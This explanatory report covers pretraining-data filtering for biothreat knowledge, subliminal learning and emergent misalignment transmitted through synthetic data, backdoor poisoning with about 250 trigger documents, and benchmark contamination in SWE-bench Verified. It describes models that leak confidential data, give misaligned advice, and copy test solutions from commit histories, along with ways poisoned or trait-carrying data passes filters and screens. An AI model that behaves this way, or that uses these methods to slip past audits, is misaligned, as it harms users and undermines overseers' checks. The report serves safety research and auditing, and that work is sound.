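O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. This cut the share removed from that final stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

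The threshold made a large difference. In another version, the team used the classifier throughout and raised its threshold to 0.5, and the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If a developer names a classifier but not its threshold, readers therefore learn little about what the filter removed.

Filtering was cheap. Building the classifier and running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

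### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The table shows the results. Random guessing would score 25% on the two biology measures.

| Model | Biology test, multiple choice | Biology test, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
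| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The second biology measure uses the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, without showing them together. The filtered models did little better than guessing on this measure. They stayed well above chance on the multiple-choice version, where a model can sometimes work out the answer from how the options are written. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team had already dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them without seeing the question.

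O'Brien and colleagues report that they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. This is a fair description of the weak filter, but the strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points.

The team then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. This test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. The team fine-tuned each model on the target papers for 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

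Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard, was much more fragile than data filtering. It fine-tunes an already trained model so that hazardous subjects disrupt its internal processing. Further training soon undid this effect, even when the text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Three hundred million tokens is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In a blog post about the study, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the group calls the models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

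Filtering also failed to stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a short passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A chatbot with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers argue that a person could use the same search tool without the model, though a model might still help a novice understand the results. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the passages, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at once.

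A safety case could use verified filtering to argue that a model's weights contain little of the target knowledge. If the product has web search, the safety case would need more than filtering to argue that the product cannot help someone create a biological threat.

The result may also hold only for factual knowledge. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to answer a virology question, but can be rude or compliant without having seen any particular document. Filtering by subject also does not remove harmless-looking data that makes a model behave badly.

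### Anthropic's filter and two newer methods

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested filtering on a broader subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, and replaced the removed documents with others so that both models in a pair trained on the same number. At a filter threshold of 0.939, the score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop.

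The comparison of classifiers is perhaps more useful to an auditor. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. Of the six methods they tested on these examples, a large model with written instructions did best. It needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this second check, filtering no longer reduced the score for harmful knowledge but raised it slightly. The team suspects that the invented examples differed too much from real pretraining documents. High recall in testing can therefore be a poor guide to how well a classifier will filter the corpus if the test documents do not resemble it.

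All these filters keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead, so a general article can stay in the corpus without its hazardous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

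Token filtering comes in two forms. The developer can replace each unwanted token with a blank marker, or leave the text in the corpus, where the model can read it as context but is not trained to predict it. An auditor who searched the corpus after the second kind of filtering would find the unwanted text and might wrongly conclude that the developer had lied about filtering it. To check the claim, the auditor would need the record of which tokens the model was not trained to predict.

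In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter out medical documents, then interrupt ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the documents they removed. In a model of about one billion parameters, it then took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The developer of such a model could truthfully say that it used the dangerous documents only for suppression, but not that they played no part in training.

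Even 2.09 million tokens is far fewer than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one did, which a model can probably achieve partly by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with exam questions. A claim that a model "resists tampering" therefore needs to name the test as well as the amount of training.

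### What developers disclose

Developers increasingly mention filtering as a safeguard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, covers filtering in one sentence. OpenAI reused its CBRN filters from GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without this cut. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut had no substantial effect. This is weak evidence against filtering, because half of a dataset may be enough to learn most of what it contains, and the two models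 differed in other ways too.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says the company uses safety classifiers and its Moderation API to help keep harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, out of its training data. Meta states in *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* that protections for its Muse Spark model begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model's chemical and biological capabilities likely reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. An auditor should check whether the model Meta tested had already trained on filtered data, because if it had, filtering alone did not keep these capabilities below that level.

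The table compares what two research studies and OpenAI have published.

| Detail | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | OpenAI, for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knowledge like that in 24,453 listed papers | CBRN weapons, set out in written rules | "Hazardous biosecurity knowledge" in particular |
| Filter | 6,178 terms, then a named classifier | Small fine-tuned language model | Reused from GPT-4o |
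| Threshold | Two terms, then a score of 0.0105 | 0.939 | Not given |
| Recall | 98% for the keyword list | Combined score for recall and precision (0.94), on invented documents | Not given |
| Share removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Not given | Not given; several biology datasets halved |
| Effect on the model | Compared with an unfiltered twin | Compared with an unfiltered twin | Compared with a different model |

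Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid such details because of competition and copyright risk (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. These reasons explain why a company might hide its data sources, but they are less convincing for withholding details about a filter. A rival or a copyright holder would learn very little about where the data came from if a company published the filter's threshold, its recall and the share of documents it removed.

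### What 99% recall leaves behind

If a corpus of one billion documents contains one million on the target subject, a filter with 99% recall misses 10,000 of them. At 98% recall, about that of the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, it misses 20,000.

A random sample of 30,000 documents would probably contain none of the target documents the filter missed, so the auditor has to estimate recall from labelled documents, and that estimate is uncertain too. If the filter catches 990 of 1,000 labelled target documents, its true recall could plausibly be from 98.2% to 99.5%. Between about 5,000 and 18,000 target documents would then remain in the corpus.

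Showing that no more than 250 target documents remain would require a recall of 99.975%. By the 3/*n* rule, the filter would have to catch every one of 12,000 labelled target documents to demonstrate that recall. O'Brien and colleagues had nearly that many, about 10,800, but the keyword list missed around 2% of them. About two thirds were machine-written versions of the same papers, rewritten as articles, lectures and exams, so the set provided less independent evidence than its size suggests. Such a set is also weak evidence of how well the filter would catch a forum post or a text in another language.

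The effect of the documents that a filter misses depends on the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, a list that missed about 2% of labelled documents was enough to reduce the strongly filtered model to chance on one of the two biology measures. A larger model might learn more from the same documents, so measuring recall cannot replace testing what the finished model knows.

### Rewriting "we filtered dangerous biology"

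The table shows how a developer could turn this sentence into a requirement that an auditor can check. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject definition | Practical help with the agents and methods listed in a confidential annex; news, textbooks and public health advice are outside the definition | Two experts label the same sample separately and compare their answers |
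| Filter version | Keyword list 3.1 and classifier 2.4, each with a published hash, run on all pretraining and fine-tuning data, including synthetic text | Compare the hashes and read the processing logs |
| Threshold | No remaining document has two listed terms and a classifier score above 0.01 | Run the filter again on the whole final corpus |
| Recall | At least 99% on 12,000 labelled target documents that the filter's builders have not seen, with separate figures for each language and type of text | The auditor holds the documents and runs the filter on them |
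| Share removed | The developer reports the documents and tokens removed from each source | Count both versions of the corpus, and read a sample of the removed documents |
| Behavioural test | Without search, the model scores at most three points above chance on a named test, and stays below an unfiltered model after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the subject | The auditor runs the test and the fine-tuning |

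The threshold check needs no sampling, but it shows only that the filter would remove nothing more from the corpus the auditor sees. The auditor needs separate proof that the released weights were trained on that corpus.

The behavioural test is the most expensive part, because it needs a model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, and training a second version of a leading commercial model would cost far more. A cheaper option is to train two small models, one on a sample of the filtered corpus and one on a sample of the original. The Olmo team used a similar method to test new data sources, but the result might not carry over to the large model.

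For token filtering or suppression, the requirement should also specify whether the developer deleted the unwanted text, left it in place without training the model to predict it, or used it in suppression steps.

### Objections to filtering

Filters remove a lot of harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, even the filter that included a classifier discarded a news story about oil prices that mentioned Covid, an encyclopedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rate is probably high, but report that the models' general scores barely fell. EleutherAI concludes that removing too little is the more common danger.

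This reply is reasonable for most subjects but weaker for those closest to biological threats. Both sets of MMLU questions in the study's main comparison exclude virology, so they cannot show whether a filtered model would be less useful to someone developing a vaccine. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter harmed ordinary chemistry and biology most. A specification should therefore set a minimum score on legitimate questions in neighbouring fields, as well as a maximum on dangerous ones.

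Precision, the share of removed documents that are on the subject, becomes a problem in very large corpora. In the example of one billion documents, a filter that flagged 1% of the harmless ones would discard about 10 million of them, roughly ten for every target document it caught. A second classifier can recover many of these, and token filtering discards less of each document. Rathi and Radford also found that a mediocre classifier can work well if the developer lowers its threshold and has enough computing power to train a larger model. However, aggressive filtering made their models worse at everything.

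Filtering is less certain to work on the largest models. It became more effective as models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones. They warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few more in its prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving monitoring software more chances to detect it. Their labels also came from models much more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer training a frontier model may not have a more capable one to label its data.

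Filtering has also had problems in models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in these models after developers remove dangerous pathogens from the training data, and that common techniques can recover it. This does not refute the language-model results, because biological sequences differ a good deal from written text and related organisms share much of their genetic code. But an auditor should try to recover the knowledge before accepting "we removed the data" as proof that a model lacks it.

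The last objection is that a precise definition of dangerous biology could be dangerous. A complete keyword list would point readers to the material the developer wants to keep from them, as a public removal log would have done for LAION. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered dataset as a precaution, even though their subject was only a stand-in for dangerous biology.

The developer can keep the definition, keyword list and test questions confidential but publish a hash of each, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. A body with suitable experts and security, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could then check the filter and publish the recall, the share removed and the test scores. The public would have to trust that body's judgement of what counts as biological-threat text, but would know that someone other than the developer had checked the filter.

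## Data that passes inspection and still changes behaviour

A filter for biological-threat text can work because the documents it removes contain the dangerous knowledge, but some traits can pass into a model from data that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues described the clearest case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference.

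### A preference carried by numbers

The experiment is a five-step form of distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with the original code in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves a certain animal.
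2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on these numbers. A control student trains on numbers that the model wrote without any such prompt.
5. They ask both students to name their favourite animal.

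The replication confirmed the effect for several animals and found a larger effect for politicians. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher favoured Trump did so in about 78%. Both students were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Training on the politician data also made the model less likely to decline questions about politicians, although nobody had instructed the teacher to encourage this.

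Van der Weijden and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, though a better classifier might do more. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in some small models, the overall frequency of each number accounted for 40% to 92% of the effect. No single line in such a dataset causes the effect, so reading it line by line won't show an auditor what to remove.

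The effect does not hold for every animal or every model. After training on numbers from teacher models with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### The role of a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain how unrelated data can carry a trait. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that training for the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *δ*. For any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* describes how small changes in the weights affect the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce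 the squared difference, its weights move by

*ηJᵀJδ*,

where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

*δ* · *ηJᵀJδ* = *η*‖*Jδ*‖².

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ, whatever the input is about. If *δ* came from a small training step towards the trait, the student also moves towards the trait.

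*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simple demonstration, also from the original study, that uses small networks with two sets of outputs. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits with one set, while the other set gets no training. A student network with the same initial weights as the teacher then learns to copy the teacher's untrained outputs on images of random noise. The student becomes able to recognise digits even though it never sees a digit or a label.

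*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem describes a single step close to the shared starting point and does not guarantee the result of a long training run. The theorem also fails if the student starts from different weights, because *J* is then different. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that taking synthetic data only from an unrelated model would be an easy safeguard.

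Tang and colleagues tested this on small open models and found that the safeguard only partly works. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
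| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians exclude students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. Other researchers have transferred preferences between model families more readily with ordinary prose, which can convey more meaning than numbers.

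Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the effect disappears when they fine-tune all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights of a large model may therefore face less risk, but the evidence is too limited for a safety case to rely on this.

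### Misalignment that survives a filter

A liking for owls is harmless, but students can also pick up misalignment, such as a tendency to give dangerous or unethical advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used each teacher to train an aligned student on harmless prompts.

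In one version, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only supplied the probability that it would have written each token. Another AI model screened the answers before the student learned from them and removed 15% to 20%. The screen was stricter than the test the researchers later used to count misaligned answers. The Llama student still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the screen. The results for two other models were similar.

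The screen failed because the teacher's influence came through its scores rather than the text. An auditor who received the corpus would find acceptable answers written by a model that was aligned when training began. A specification limited to documents would not cover the scores.

Text that the teacher wrote is closer to what most people mean by synthetic data. Askin and colleagues filtered such text to the same standard, and the Llama student trained on it had a misalignment rate of 29.8%, compared with 52.1% for its teachers. They did not report results for unfiltered text, so the filter may have lowered the student's rate. Much less misalignment passed to the student when the teacher answered mathematics problems instead of general questions.

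Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar problem in data for AI agents. Each training example was a record of an agent using software tools to complete a task. In some, the agent did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 examples at a time, then measured how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

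| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Generated with harmful actions, which a model then removed | 24.6% |
| Generated with harmful actions, left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the generating model's intent affects the whole record, perhaps through its choice of tools or the order of its steps, but does not establish how. The study used one student model and tested leaking with a single prompt, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. The fine-tuned models also showed no scheming in separate tests.

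*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Sometimes a reader can see the flaw in the data but would not expect its effect to be so broad. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports reproducing it in four models, at rates of 17% to 35%.

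Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder to catch in an audit. A filter for dangerous content is unlikely to remove a plausible but wrong answer about brakes, and a reader may need a mechanic's knowledge to notice the mistake.

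*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also offers an explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The model had probably learned to imitate such characters in pretraining. Imitating one is an easy way to produce bad advice, but it also makes the model behave badly on other subjects.

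Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to find out how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. It appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only at 75% for code. A specification could set a limit well below these figures, and checking it would take little work, since finding no errors in 60 randomly chosen answers is enough to support a limit of 5%. However, the internal feature was already more active at 5%, when the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment, so nobody can yet say that 5% is safe.

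Later training can also reverse the effect. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign the model trained on insecure code. A true claim about one fine-tuning dataset can therefore be a poor guide to the finished model, which also depends on later training.

### A small number of documents

A percentage limit is the wrong kind of requirement for some behaviours. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to see how many malicious documents an attacker would need to place in a pretraining corpus. The implanted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and otherwise work normally.

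About 250 documents were enough to change a model's behaviour at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no clear difference to the number of documents needed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A corpus could therefore meet a requirement to be 99.999% clean and still contain enough of them, and a random sample would probably include none.

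Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more documents. They did not test whether the behaviours would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines implanted preferences and reports that fine-tuning left less than 15% of the effect in the two largest models. Those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it is hard to say what would happen in a commercial model.

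### Records of where synthetic data came from

These results mean that a specification that covers only content is incomplete. Two datasets can satisfy it and look equally harmless to a reader, yet affect the model differently. In Dixit's experiment, Gemini's harmless examples led to more leaking than Claude's, although the tasks and instructions were the same. The most direct remedy is to require a record of how the developer produced the synthetic data.

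The European form asks developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data, but a name is not enough. In the number experiments, the same model wrote both the control data and the data that carried the trait, and only the system prompt differed. Gemini likewise produced both the harmful and the harmless agent records. A useful record would therefore include:

- the exact version of the generating model, and the model it was fine-tuned from
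- the full instructions it received, including any system prompt
- every later step, such as filtering or rewriting, and the model that carried it out
- any model that scored the student's answers during training

An auditor could use the record to check whether teacher and student share a starting model, and could test the teacher for unwanted traits. Such a test is informative but can mislead. When Tang and colleagues reworded the documents that gave a teacher its preference, one change made the teacher's preference stronger, but the student picked up less of it. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on also requires examining its training data. For commercial models, this could mean following the records back through several generations.

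The records would also be hard to verify. An auditor could run the named model with the recorded instructions and compare the new output with the dataset. But if the developer had left one sentence of the system prompt out of the record, the new output and the dataset might still look almost identical, as the panda numbers did. Logs made automatically during generation would be better evidence than a description written later. Neither would cover AI-written text that a crawler had collected from the web, since its origin is usually unknown.

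### Predicting the effect before training

Another approach is to forecast how a dataset will change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common. The researchers found the answers by training the models and testing them with multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option.

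Leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not.

The researchers' own system scored 0.801 on a test that used new datasets and stronger models than those in the system's training data. An AI auditor first samples the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how consistently the data pushes towards a specific failure, and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A statistical model then combines these two scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already gave the misaligned answer.

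These forecasts are a promising way to decide which datasets need closer inspection, but they are too inaccurate to justify approving one. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. The fine-tuning datasets had only 1,000 examples each. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to remove rows from a real dataset, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

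The forecaster also relies on an AI model to detect something wrong in the text, so it would probably do worse on number sequences or filtered agent records, which may contain nothing to detect.

### Testing the model as well as the data

A developer can also pair each claim about data with a test of the trained model. The developer then doesn't need to understand how a trait passes from the data to the model, provided the test can detect it. Scores on Dixit's general safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they did not show which models leaked more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. Askin and colleagues found that it spreads more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. A developer who fine-tunes a model to tutor students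 in medicine should therefore test its tutoring in other subjects, not only its medical knowledge.

The system prompt can matter even more. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%, and 0.9% with a prompt that called the student Qwen. An auditor should therefore test a model with both the prompts used in training and those planned for deployment, and the developer would have to disclose these prompts.

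Training a control model without the data in question is expensive for pretraining data but often affordable for fine-tuning data. An auditor with access to the weights can also look for internal changes, such as the feature that Wang and colleagues saw before any misbehaviour. If a test finds a problem, gradient-based methods may help identify the examples responsible.

Behavioural tests are weakest at detecting a behaviour that appears only after a phrase the tester does not know. The model can pass every ordinary test, so the auditor has to rely on the data and on records of who could add to it.

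## Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data

A behavioural test is also poor evidence if its questions were in the model's training data. Most public tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Many are on the web, where crawlers collect them.

Contamination matters for safety because developers use benchmark scores when deciding how to release a model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that benchmark results inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. A contaminated capability test makes a model look more capable than it is. This may lead to unnecessary safeguards. It can also hide real progress, because a much more capable successor gains few points on a test the older model had partly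 memorised. Contamination of a safety test is probably worse, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a public set of harmful prompts might still comply when someone rewords them.

### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding ability for about two years. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The original human fix, known as the gold patch, is public on GitHub, along with discussions and release notes that describe it.

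*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) presents evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter of that name and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

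The company then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and could use up to 15 turns to try to elicit details it had not supplied. One AI judge graded how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced exact details of the problem or the gold patch for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix to a username check, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so its audit shows that the benchmark leaked but not how much this raised scores.

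In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure memorisation by having human experts reveal each problem description to a model piece by piece and look for correct details in its answers that they had not yet given. Every model produced such details in more than 65% of tasks, and details of the patch or the hidden tests in more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overstates how much of the benchmark the models had memorised, because naming the right file counted, and a model that knows a popular project well can often guess the file. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models gave the correct file path up to 76% of the time for the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it.

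Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
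| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.0. A benchmark maker who only paraphrases the questions would therefore remove little of the advantage.

To find out whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, the researchers tried it on 110 problems that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but the sample was small and the model solved so few problems that the test could have missed a modest effect. Some of the drop on the older tasks may also reflect legitimate knowledge, since a programmer who knows a project well would also work more slowly if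 someone renamed everything in it.

Memorisation seems to matter most on hard tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated cases lowered the scores of the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by up to 11.8% of their original value. On problems that take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%.

### Whether to keep reporting the scores

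OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, partly because of contamination and partly because of faulty tasks. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its questioning method had found fewer and milder leaks, but withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Those models found the answers during the test, so keeping the benchmark out of the training data would not have prevented the copying.

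Anthropic kept reporting the scores but added a check for memorisation. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. An AI auditor compared each model-written patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the solution, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem where any compared model had produced a suspicious patch. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

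Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. The evidence supports this conclusion better for Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models than for its 93.9% score. A model could have memorised a bug's location but written its own fix, which the check would miss. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged problems.

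OpenAI's review identified about 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview's higher score means it passed at least about 51 of them. It may have remembered the answers, but it may also have guessed unstated requirements from the style of the project, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Publishing the results for those 82 tasks separately would help an auditor decide between these explanations.

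Later practice was stricter. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. The research group Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

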